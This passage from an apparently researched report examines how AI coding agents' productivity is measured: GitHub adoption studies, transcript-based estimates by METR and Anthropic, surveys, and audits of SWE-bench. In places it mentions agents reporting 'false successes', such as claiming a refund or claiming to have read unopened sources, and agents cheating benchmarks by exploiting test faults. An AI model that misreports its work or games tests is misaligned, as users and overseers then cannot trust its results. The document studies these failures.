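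Some useful work may never appear in the ticket count. In a post about a preliminary version of the study, Jellyfish suggests that engineers may use the time they save to test more, review code more carefully or tidy old code. It also suggests that firms may be giving agents low-risk maintenance instead of important new features. If so, the number of resolved issues understates the benefit. Jellyfish sells tools for tracking returns on AI, so it has a commercial interest in the idea that better measurement will reveal those returns, but the idea is reasonable.

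The revised paper also simulates software output over the five years to 2031. Output rises by 57.8% if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as quickly as coding. Woodruff worries that managers will respond to such figures by making approval easier. Merges would then rise even if no one had found a faster way to check the work, and more false successes would count as output.

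### From code to releases and users

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a wider gap among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. The study combined their public activity with Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools, and compared three generations of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work independently and submit a finished pull request.

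The estimated effects shrink at each step from code to release. Developers who had adopted all three generations produced 17.3 times as many lines of code as they would have without them. They made 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests, worked on 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. Agents that work alongside the developer, taken by themselves, raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

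These effects are far larger than those at Chen and Stratton's firms, partly because the two studies average differently. Chen and Stratton measured whole firms, including employees who rarely used the tools. Demirer and colleagues averaged each adopter's percentage change, which gives great weight to people who had been doing little. If one developer goes from one commit a week to two and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but the total rises by 11%. Before adopting an agent, the typical developer in the study made only two or three commits a week.

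Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week one year earlier. They looked a year back because many current developers use AI privately, so a present-day control group might include undetected users. However, any general rise in activity between the two years could be mistaken for an effect of AI. To check this, they applied the same method to developers who had adopted non-AI tools and found very small effects, so the method probably did not produce most of the increase.

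Part of the drop between commits and releases may come from comparing different developers. A percentage change can't be calculated for developers who published no releases in the 11 weeks before adoption, so the release analysis excludes them. The analysis of Claude Code included 17,346 adopters for commits but only 2,800 for releases. AI had larger effects on less active developers, and people who publish releases regularly are probably more active than most. The exclusion also removes anyone whose first release came after adopting an agent, which could make agents look less useful than they are.

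Releases also vary in size. Each may contain one small fix or twenty new features, so a team can deliver more software without releasing more often.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. In their model, if output at one stage grows by a factor *A*, output at the next stage grows by:

[θ*A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

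Here θ measures how strongly the later stage depends on material from the earlier one, and σ measures how easily extra material can replace human effort. The estimate of σ is 0.25, so extra material replaces very little human effort. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 21%, and even an unlimited supply would raise it by only 26%.

The researchers chose the value of σ that fits the shrinking effects, so the estimate does not show that human bottlenecks cause them. The effects would also shrink if much of the extra code were unfinished or useless and people discarded it along the way. The model assumes that agent output produces nothing until a person reviews it, so it leaves out false successes that projects accept without review. In the merge data described earlier, projects accepted about a third of agent-written pull requests with no recorded human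 review.

The study then looked at whether people used the new software. It covered Apple's and Google's app stores, the Chrome Web Store for browser extensions, and SourceForge, a download site. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 on all of them except SourceForge, where it changed little. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps did not reach even a modest audience.

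Low use is weak evidence of false success. Demirer and colleagues could not tell whether the additional apps were poor or users had not discovered them, and they had no direct measure of software quality. An app can work as its developer intended and still attract no users. The marketplaces also exclude software that companies build for their own use, and such software may need only a few users.

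### Code that people throw away

Some studies measure how much agent-written code survives. Tang and colleagues cite a finding from SWE-chat that 44% of the code agents wrote reached the developers' commits. This is lower than the rates given earlier for two kinds of session, presumably because developers kept much less of the code from other sessions.

Agents can complete a task even when much of their code is discarded, so 56% is not their failure rate. Suppose an agent writes a 100-line draft, replaces it with a better 60-line version, and tests the result with a 40-line script that it then deletes. The developer commits 60 of the 200 lines, so only 30% of the code survives even though the task is complete. Discarded code may also be useful when a developer asks for three designs in order to choose one, or has an agent build a prototype that shows an idea is not worth pursuing.

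Conversely, code can survive in full and still be a false success. In session r6748, the agent's work was preserved in a commit, but in the wrong repository. The download feature that omits orders would also have a 100% survival rate.

Code survival is more useful for estimating cost. If an agent writes and discards a lot of code for each task, the user pays for the computing time and may have to read some of the discarded code.

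### Reversals, repairs and complexity

When a project later reverses a change, that is more direct evidence that something went wrong. *Not All Agents Are Equal* found fewer reversals for Codex than for human authors and more for Devin. The agents also differed fourfold in how often their code contained signs of exposed credentials, such as passwords. The paper concludes that the choice of agent matters much more than the average difference between agents and people. A company that uses one agent therefore learns little from an average across all of them.

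In the same study, agent-written changes showed signs of security weaknesses no more often than human-written ones. They also needed no more follow-up work per line of code, and in several cases needed less. This may be because agents write cautious, conventional code, or because people give them small, clearly specified tasks. The study could not separate these explanations, and the second would mean agents had easier tasks than humans did.

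Measuring follow-up work per line can also make an agent that writes too much code look better than it is. Suppose a person implements a feature in 100 lines and 10 of them later need fixing, while an agent uses 300 lines and 20 need fixing. The agent has the lower rate, 6.7% compared with 10%, but twice as many of its lines need fixing.

Size complicates comparisons of complexity too. Claude Code's pull requests were about eight times the median size of those in the other groups. They were also more structurally complex, showed signs of security weaknesses more often, and took longer to get a first review. These differences could reflect the agent's style, or people may have given it larger jobs. To tell which, researchers would need to compare changes that do the same thing.

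A team can also fix a fault without reversing the change that caused it. In the shop example, the team would probably remove the 100-order limit in a new pull request and keep the rest of the feature, so the original change would never count as reversed. And a team can reverse sound work because its plans have changed.

*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) argues that any comparison of agents across projects should account for the repository each agent worked in. This is especially important for reversals, because a project with thorough tests and attentive maintainers may discover more faults and reverse more changes than a neglected project where the same faults go unnoticed. Without an adjustment, an agent that works mostly in careful projects could look worse than one whose failures are missed.

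### Whether developers become less careful

Agents might indirectly let more failures through by making developers complacent. Awan (2026) looked for signs of this in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, a study presented at the software engineering conference ESEM. The study compared 11 measures of behavior before and after 669 developers in 103 repositories adopted agents, with 228 developers from repositories without agent activity as a control group.

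Pull request descriptions changed the most, becoming 76.8% longer. All three measures of testing also improved, though by less, and coding effort stayed about the same. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened in the control repositories, so Awan attributes the looser reviews to wider changes in software development rather than to the adoption of agents.

A simple before-and-after comparison would have made agents look responsible for the decline in review. The control group makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Developers in the control repositories may have used AI without leaving a public trace, in which case some of its effect would appear in both groups and cancel out. Untraced use is also the problem that led Demirer and colleagues to look for matches a year earlier.

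The improvement in testing is good evidence that developers don't stop checking once they have an agent. The longer descriptions are more ambiguous. Agents often write their own pull request descriptions, so a longer one may help the reviewer or may just be a longer work report. If reviews are becoming more permissive everywhere, a merge is now weaker evidence of finished work than it was, whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

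Chen and Stratton found the opposite trend, with longer reviews and more comments. One possible reason is that they studied companies, where colleagues have to maintain the code they approve, while Awan used a dataset of GitHub pull requests. An earlier study of GitHub, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), found that reviews of Codex's pull requests took about a tenth as long as reviews of human ones, and questioned how deep such reviews could be. Projects also rejected pull requests from every agent except Devin faster than they rejected human ones. Fast review may save time when a pull request is rejected, but it may also mean that nobody looked closely at the ones that were approved.

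### When a customer stops replying

Intercom's published definition of a resolution by Fin, its customer-service agent, covers two cases. In a confirmed resolution, the customer indicates that the agent's last answer was satisfactory. In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves after that answer without asking for more help. Intercom has charged its clients for each resolution, so the definition affects their bills as well as the reported success rate.

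A customer who stops replying may have got what they needed, or may have given up, phoned instead or moved to a competitor. A customer's confirmation does not verify the work either. A customer who believed a false report of a refund, as in Advani's airline example, might well thank the agent, and the conversation would count as a confirmed resolution.

Suppose that out of 100 conversations, 25 end with the customer confirming that the problem is solved, 35 end in silence, and the agent hands the other 40 to staff. Counting silence as resolution gives a resolution rate of 60%. If 10 of the silent customers later call about the same problem, the agent has spared staff at most 50 conversations, so crediting it with 60 overstates the number by at least a fifth. Counting only the 25 confirmations would understate it.

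When a customer stops replying, a company can find out more about whether the problem was solved by checking for later calls and emails from the same customer. For a refund or a changed booking, it can also check whether the transaction took place. Customers who gave up without making contact again are harder to find, and a problem that the agent only claimed to solve will look resolved unless the customer complains.

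## How far can estimates from transcripts and surveys be trusted?

Transcripts of agent sessions show things that commit and ticket counts leave out, such as what the user asked for, what the agent reported and how the user replied. Researchers can also collect thousands of them without asking anyone to stop using AI. But a transcript often doesn't show whether the work was correct, and it cannot show how long the job would have taken by hand, so researchers have to rely on a language model's guesses for both.

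### How a transcript becomes a speedup

A transcript estimate usually takes four steps:

1. A language model reads the transcript, or a summary of it, and lists the tasks that the user wanted done.
2. It decides which of them succeeded.
3. It guesses how long a competent person would have needed to do the successful ones by hand.
4. The researchers divide that time by the time the user spent with the AI, which they take from timestamps or from another guess.

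A false success that gets past step 2 adds the full time the task would take by hand to the numerator, but only the few minutes the user spent on it to the denominator.

In February 2026, METR published a study that applied this method to 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced in January. GPT-4o condensed the agent's side of long transcripts but kept the code changes. GPT-5, the judge, then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed for the net successful output. METR instructed it to give no credit for work the user had rejected or abandoned, for setting up agents, or for fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced.

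The study measured time spent with AI by dividing each day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person typed at least one message to Claude Code. A window counted once even if the person was running several sessions. The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5x to about 13x, depending on the person.

The person with the highest figure kept an average of 2.3 main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. The author suspects that running agents in parallel increases the savings, but seven people are too few to show that it does. Some of the additional work may also have been less important.

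### Checking the judge against 34 human estimates

To check the judge's time estimates, four staff members estimated how long 26 of their own sessions would have taken by hand, and a fifth person did the same for eight sessions after seeing only the resulting pull requests and issues. The judge was typically within a factor of two or three of these 34 human estimates. The correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.83, so the judge was fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones.

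An error of that size matters a great deal when judging whether a team saves half its time, though little when judging whether AI saves no time or makes people 100 times faster. A true speedup of 2 could appear as 4 or 6 if the judge overestimated how long the work would take by hand, and its estimate was higher than the human one in most of the 34 cases.

The comparison also tested only step 3. Some sessions included failed subtasks, but the author did not separately check whether the judge could distinguish failures from successes. For one staff member, the amount of code committed each day explained about 46% of the variation in the judge's daily estimates. This suggests the estimates track real activity, but a commit can contain broken code.

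### Why the result is a soft upper bound

The study describes the savings factor as a "soft upper bound" on the true productivity gain, mainly because people use agents for jobs they would otherwise skip. Of the eight pull requests that one person reviewed for the validation, 3.5 contained work that the staff member would not have done without AI. Those 3.5 accounted for about 47% of the time the work was estimated to take by hand. If an agent takes 20 minutes to build a convenient tool that would have taken a person a day, the factor includes a day's saving, even though nobody would have spent a day building it.

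The staff are also specialists in their own projects, so they would probably have finished sooner than the generic engineer whose time the judge estimated. When the author asked several of them how much faster Claude Code had made their day's tasks, every answer was below the study's central estimate for that person, and most were below its 90% confidence interval.

The factor covers only the hours spent with Claude Code. Someone who works four hours at 4x and spends another four in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, an overall gain of 2.5x. The factor is only a rough upper bound on the overall gain because the same person might save even more time with AI tools that the transcripts do not cover, though the author thinks this unlikely for METR's staff.

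The way the study measured time probably adds to the overestimate. If a developer spends half an hour reading the agent's code or trying out a feature without typing to Claude Code, most of that half hour is missing from the total. Time spent on repairs by hand or with another tool is also missing. The windows can also overcount time, since a single short message counts as ten minutes.

### What a user's silence can show

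METR's judge looked for signs of success in the user's reactions. It counted a task as successful if the user thanked the agent, made a follow-up request that built on the work, or moved to a new topic without complaint. Its instructions were to give no credit if the agent failed and the user then left, but it tended to treat a task as successful when the user quit without objecting. Intercom does the same when it counts a customer's departure as a resolution.

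A user's silence is stronger evidence of success when the user has checked the work closely. Suppose an agent fails 20 of 100 tasks, and users never object to the 80 good ones. If they notice and reject 18 of the failures, 82 tasks draw no objection, and two of those (2.4%) are failures. If they reject 12, eight of the 88 tasks without objections (9%) are failures. If they check nothing, none of the 100 tasks draws an objection, and 20% are failures. The transcripts may look much the same in all three cases apart from the number of complaints, and few complaints could mean either good work or careless users.

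The judge received the agent's code in full and could sometimes detect a failure in it. It received only a summary of the rest of the work, with outcomes written like "Completed research on [topic]". If an agent claimed to have read sources that it never opened, the summary could repeat the claim, and the judge was instructed not to count a task as failed just because the full output was missing.

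Another weakness is that the judge read each transcript separately. Suppose a feature would take three hours by hand. A developer spends 20 minutes on it with an agent, reads "Done" and closes the session. The next day the feature turns out not to work, and the developer spends an hour getting a new agent to build it again. A judge that sees two apparently successful sessions credits six hours of work in 80 minutes, a factor of 4.5. The real factor is 2.25, because the developer has only one feature. The study lists repeated attempts like this among the cases the judge misses, along with work that somebody undoes between sessions.

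METR's judge could also be too harsh, because it gave no credit for rejected work even if the user had learned something from it. Researchers could estimate how often silent sessions contain an undetected failure by checking the results of a random sample of them, but METR's study did not do this. A more accurate LLM judge would help only where the transcript contains evidence of the failure.

### Anthropic's estimate from 100,000 conversations

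METR took its savings factor from Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), which applied the method to 100,000 conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Most were presumably ordinary chats rather than long agent sessions. Claude estimated how long a professional would have needed without AI and how long the user had spent with it. These estimates imply that, on average, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes without AI and Claude reduced that time by about 80%. In the most extreme case, users spent 11 minutes developing curricula that Claude estimated would otherwise have taken 4.5 hours.

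Anthropic then used these estimates to project the effect on the US economy. It grouped the conversations by task using O*NET, a catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and combined the gains in a weighted average:

productivity gain = sum over tasks of [weight × ln(time without AI / time with AI)]

The weight combines the share of an occupation's working time spent on the task, which Claude also estimated, with the occupation's share of total US wages. Tasks that did not appear in the conversations were assumed to have no gain. If the whole economy took ten years to adopt the AI models of late 2025, labor productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year, which would roughly double its recent growth rate. Anthropic described this as an exercise and not a prediction, because the calculation held AI capabilities fixed.

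The company tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tickets with recorded completion times. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts, although Claude saw only each ticket's title and description. It tended to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones. The test did not measure the accuracy of the other half of the fraction, the time people spend when they use AI.

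Checking should appear in that half. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not count time spent outside the conversation, such as validating Claude's work or refining it into a finished product, so the amount of checking these users did is unknown. For the average task, an 80% saving means 18 minutes instead of 90. If the user then spends another 18 minutes checking the result, the saving falls to 60% and the speedup falls from 5 to 2.5. If checking doubled the time with AI for every task, the projected gain would fall from 1.8% a year to roughly 1%.

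### What changed when Anthropic counted failures

The November estimate also did not account for tasks that Claude failed. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) added a success rate to its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes the data as one million Claude.ai conversations and one million transcripts from the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call the model. All date from November 2025.

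The *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026) adjusted its forecast for task success and put the gain at 1.2 percentage points a year using success rates from Claude.ai, and at 1.0 points using those from the API, where the tasks were harder. The Decoder described the forecast as cut roughly in half. The API figure is close to that, at 44% below the unadjusted forecast, but the Claude.ai figure is only a third lower.

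When Claude succeeded, it seemed to save more time on harder tasks. It sped up tasks that require a college-level education by a factor of 12, compared with 9 for high-school-level tasks, according to the January *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026). But it completed only 66% of the college-level tasks successfully. If users did the other 34% by hand after a failed attempt, the average task would take 1/12 + 0.34, or about 42%, of the original time, which reduces the speedup from 12 to 2.4. This assumes that failed attempts take as long as successful ones and produce nothing useful, which is probably too pessimistic.

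The success rate has the same weakness as METR's judge, because it also comes from transcripts. Anthropic calculated it by asking Claude questions about each one. If Claude overlooked failures in a tenth of the tasks it called successful, and people later had to redo them, the speedup in the example would fall again, from 2.4 to 2.0. In API traffic, there may be no user to point out a failure, since the requests often come from an automated system.

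The adjustment is still clearly better than counting every conversation as finished work. It lowered the projected gain by between a third and nearly half with no change in how fast Claude worked, which shows how much the estimate depends on how success is defined. But it leaves out the time users spend checking. Anthropic (2026) used the same measures in its March report, on conversations from one week in February.

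### A stricter rule for coding sessions

Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions measured success in two ways but did not estimate time savings. Judged success is a language model's opinion of the transcript, while verified success also requires a hard signal, as described earlier. Anthropic used another classifier to rate evidence of failure, such as errors, repeated attempts or complaints.

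| Estimate | How it decides that a task succeeded | What happens if the user leaves in silence |
|---|---|---|
| METR's transcript study | A language model looks for approval, rejection or a change of topic | The task usually counts |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | It doesn't; every conversation contributes | The task counts |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Claude assesses the transcript | The task counts if Claude thinks it succeeded |
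| Claude Code, judged success | A language model assesses the transcript | The task counts if the model thinks it succeeded |
| Claude Code, verified success | The same, plus a hard signal | The task counts only if there is other evidence, such as a commit or passing tests |

The choice of rule also changes comparisons between users. Sessions by people who seemed new to the subject reached at least partial success 77% of the time, compared with 91–92% for those with intermediate skill or better. Verified success was 15% for the novices and 28–33% for the more skilled users, who therefore looked about twice as successful by that measure. The more skilled users may have done better work, but they may also have run more tests and saved more commits, which leave the evidence needed to count a success as verified.

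Anthropic raised a similar doubt about managers, who had the highest rate of verified success of any large occupational group. Managers may be good at directing agents, or they may just be more likely to say when they are satisfied, which would raise their rate because the measure counts explicit approval.

Anthropic checked some of its classifiers against telemetry and found code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labeled as creating or modifying code. This confirms that the classifiers can identify the kind of work, which is much easier than determining whether the work was correct. Anthropic also warned that some sessions are too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth.

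### Speed and value in METR's survey

Surveys ask users directly, so researchers don't have to guess what a silent user thought. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent said AI let them do their tasks three times as fast. When METR asked in three different ways how much more value respondents produced, the medians were between 1.4x and 2x.

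METR expected the gap because AI can speed up work by more than it increases the value of what gets done. Suppose a researcher uses AI to finish an experiment in five hours instead of ten, then spends an hour building a data dashboard that would have taken 19 hours by hand. The two jobs would have taken 29 hours by hand and took six with AI, a speedup of 4.8x. But if the dashboard is of little use, the researcher has produced one experiment in six hours instead of ten, a gain in value of only about 1.7x. Asking about value corrects for much of the additional low-priority work that inflates transcript estimates.

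Survey respondents may find it hard to say how much AI changes the value of their work. One version of METR's question asked how long it would take to deliver equally valuable work without AI, another asked how many copies of the respondent without AI the team would need, and a third asked what fraction of the value would remain without AI. METR designed the first and third to give matching answers, but they differed noticeably. The overall pattern of answers was moderately consistent, and METR removed only ten of the original 359 respondents for poor data.

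Consistent answers are weak evidence of accuracy, because a person who believes that an agent finished a job will count it as finished in every version of the question. In METR's 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff, who knew about that finding, reported the lowest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR leans weakly toward thinking that this knowledge made their answers more accurate, but they may have overcorrected, or their work may have suited AI less well.

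METR looked closely at seven respondents who gave at least two answers of 10x or more. In two cases, it could see some of the work and was confident that the person had overstated the gain. In two others, the descriptions did not match METR's sense of what agents could do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. The remaining two gave too little detail to judge. These were the most extreme answers, so they are a poor guide to the typical respondent.

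The sample may also be unrepresentative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and many other respondents came from its staff's professional networks. People who use AI a lot reported larger gains, and they may have been more willing to answer. METR still considers averages this high plausible. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, which is consistent with a large benefit. METR treats that answer as weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the value of faster work.

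Surveys inside AI companies have similar problems. METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had used a staff survey to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, citing its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

Later, Anthropic's staff estimated that a newer model, Mythos, made them about four times as productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, points out that if this were literally true, Anthropic should value having the model as much as having every technical employee work four times as many hours, in meetings as well as in coding. Redwood considers that very unlikely. The employees may have been thinking only of the tasks they used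 AI for.

### Research acceleration at Anthropic

METR later tried to measure whether AI was speeding up a company's research without relying mainly on what staff believed. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

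Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's main calculation, which compared how fast Anthropic's capability index, a single measure combining benchmark scores, rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The 1.4 figure might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

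Like the running-time score in METR's fixed-task pilot, the index does not depend on self-report. But benchmarks contain tasks with clear answers, and agents may be speeding up progress on these more than on work that is hard to score. METR also noted that the benchmarks were becoming saturated, with the best models close to the maximum score.

A company can also make faster progress by adding people or computers, without becoming more productive. METR therefore looked at records of training compute and staffing, which don't depend on opinions or on how easy a task is to score. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also used employee surveys. Both the surveys and the interviews have the weaknesses described above.

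AI's share of the acceleration is much less certain than the benchmark trend. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. With the 1.9 estimate, AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). The 80% figure rests on METR's judgment of all the evidence, because no experiment compared Anthropic's research with and without AI.

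Outsiders can't check most of that judgment. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said these details could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. It may be, but METR cautioned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

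Redaction can make a public estimate less informative. In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the acceleration due to AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public statement was therefore consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but "roughly two" would have told readers more.

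The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra concluded from the public assessment that the company had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

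METR took no payment for the assessment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and it published its disagreements with the company, but it depended on Anthropic for the data. Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models, whose scores are an important part of the case. Mowshowitz points out that the released models' scores alone could also fit a single jump in capability with Mythos and no lasting change in the rate of progress.

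## How much of a benchmark score survives an audit?

Most coding benchmarks avoid the main weakness of transcripts and surveys because automatic tests decide whether the agent succeeded. But these tests can also be wrong, and audits have found many faults in the ones the industry relied on most.

### How a coding benchmark scores an agent

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its problems from resolved issues, such as bug reports, in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of code changes). OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that two sets of tests then check the patch. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second checks that the patch has not broken something else, so it passes on the old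 code and should still pass afterwards. The agent sees neither set, and it gets credit only if every test passes.

A score of 60% therefore means that 60% of the patches passed all their tests. The share of issues that the agent really resolved can be different for three reasons:

- A wrong patch can pass because the tests do not cover the part that is missing or broken.
- A right patch can fail because the tests require something that the issue did not mention.
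- An agent can cheat, by exploiting a fault in the test set-up or using a method that the task forbids.

Weak tests and cheating make agents look better than they are, and overly strict tests make them look worse. Let *s* be the share of an agent's patches that are right, *r* the share of right patches that fail, and *u* the share of wrong patches that pass, whether through weak tests or cheating. Then:

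score = *s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)*u*

Suppose a benchmark rejects 10% of correct patches (*r*) and accepts 20% of wrong ones (*u*). An agent that gets 60% of its patches right then scores 62%, which is close to its true rate, although 8 of every 62 passes are wrong. An agent that gets 20% right scores 34%, and one that gets 95% right scores 86.5%. With fixed error rates, scores are too high for weak agents and too low for strong ones, so they also understate progress. Real error rates probably change over time, because a better agent's mistakes may be harder to catch and newer agents may cheat more.

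### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove the faulty problems from the original benchmark. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, three engineers per problem, and OpenAI kept 500. Companies then routinely reported SWE-bench Verified scores for new models. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting them.

One reason was an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description for 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. For example, the tests for one problem tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the description, so a patch that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail.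 In another 18.8%, the tests covered features missing from the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a pull request that had fixed three.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, and there may be more flawed problems among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the whole benchmark "Flawed".

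If no agent could pass those 82 problems, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score was already 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so the slow progress may have been due more to the tests than to the agents.

The audit is much weaker evidence about wrong patches that pass. OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, and problems with weak tests are easier to pass, so they were less likely to be chosen. The audit therefore does not settle whether the faults made agents look better or worse overall.

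OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the problems and solutions during training. It had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or details of the description word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, GPT-5.2 correctly recalled which version of the software had introduced an option that the tests required but the description did not specify.

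Those 31 problems account for about 6 percentage points of the score. A patch that an agent remembers is poor evidence of how the agent would handle an unsolved issue, even though the patch may work and remembering it is not cheating in the sense used here.

### The replacement had faults too

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and the company has withdrawn its recommendation.

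An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers examined each suspicious task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%).

The two reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete work pass. The engineers saw this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review that relied on agents. These tests inflate scores, so an audit done mostly by AI may miss many of the faults that make agents look better than they are.

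The counts alone do not show whether 80.3% is too high or too low. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points, so at least 10 points of the score come from broken tasks that the agent passed. The agent could have passed every broken task and solved 72% of the sound ones, or passed about a third of the broken tasks and solved all the sound ones. Narrowing that range would require rescoring the agent on the sound tasks alone and fixing the tests that accept incomplete work.

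### What maintainers would merge

Even a sound test covers only part of what a project needs, because maintainers also want readable code that follows the project's conventions. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches written by agents, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches covered 95 problems and came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5.

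The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub without knowing who had written them. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR asked them to apply their usual standards but not to object if a patch lacked new tests, which made the review easier on the agents.

Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these, although they rated about 85% as at least four fifths of the way to being mergeable. METR then divided the acceptance rates for agents by 68%. If an agent's patches passed the tests on 60% of problems and maintainers would merge them on 24%, its adjusted merge rate would be 35%.

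After this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The agents' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. We get this figure by assuming that maintainers arbitrarily rejected agents' patches as often as human ones. If we assume instead that every rejection was deserved, no adjustment is needed and the gap is 35 points.

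Some of the rejected patches did not fix the issue or broke other code, so the benchmark had counted incorrect work as a success. Others worked but were badly written. The reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its patches passed without solving the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was considerably weaker than the Anthropic models.

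A productivity estimate should treat these faults differently. A broken patch may become a hidden failure if the developer believes it works, whereas clumsy code that fixes the bug has already done part of the job. The value of that part depends on how long the rest takes, which the next section covers.

METR also looked for errors that make agents look worse. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a patch worth merging for only one problem (3.7%). This result may be compatible with OpenAI's finding that many tests reject correct work. A patch rejected by a faulty test can still be wrong, and OpenAI looked only at problems that a strong model often failed. With only 27 problems in METR's sample, the true rate could also be as high as about 19%.

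The most serious objection to the comparison is that the agents had only one try. A human contributor usually revises a patch after a reviewer comments on it, and the 47 human patches had already been through that process. An agent could probably fix many of the style problems if somebody pointed them out, and better instructions might have prevented some of them. METR accepts this and does not claim to have found a limit on what agents can do. The result still matters to anyone who counts a passing test as a finished task, because it shows how much work can remain after the tests pass.

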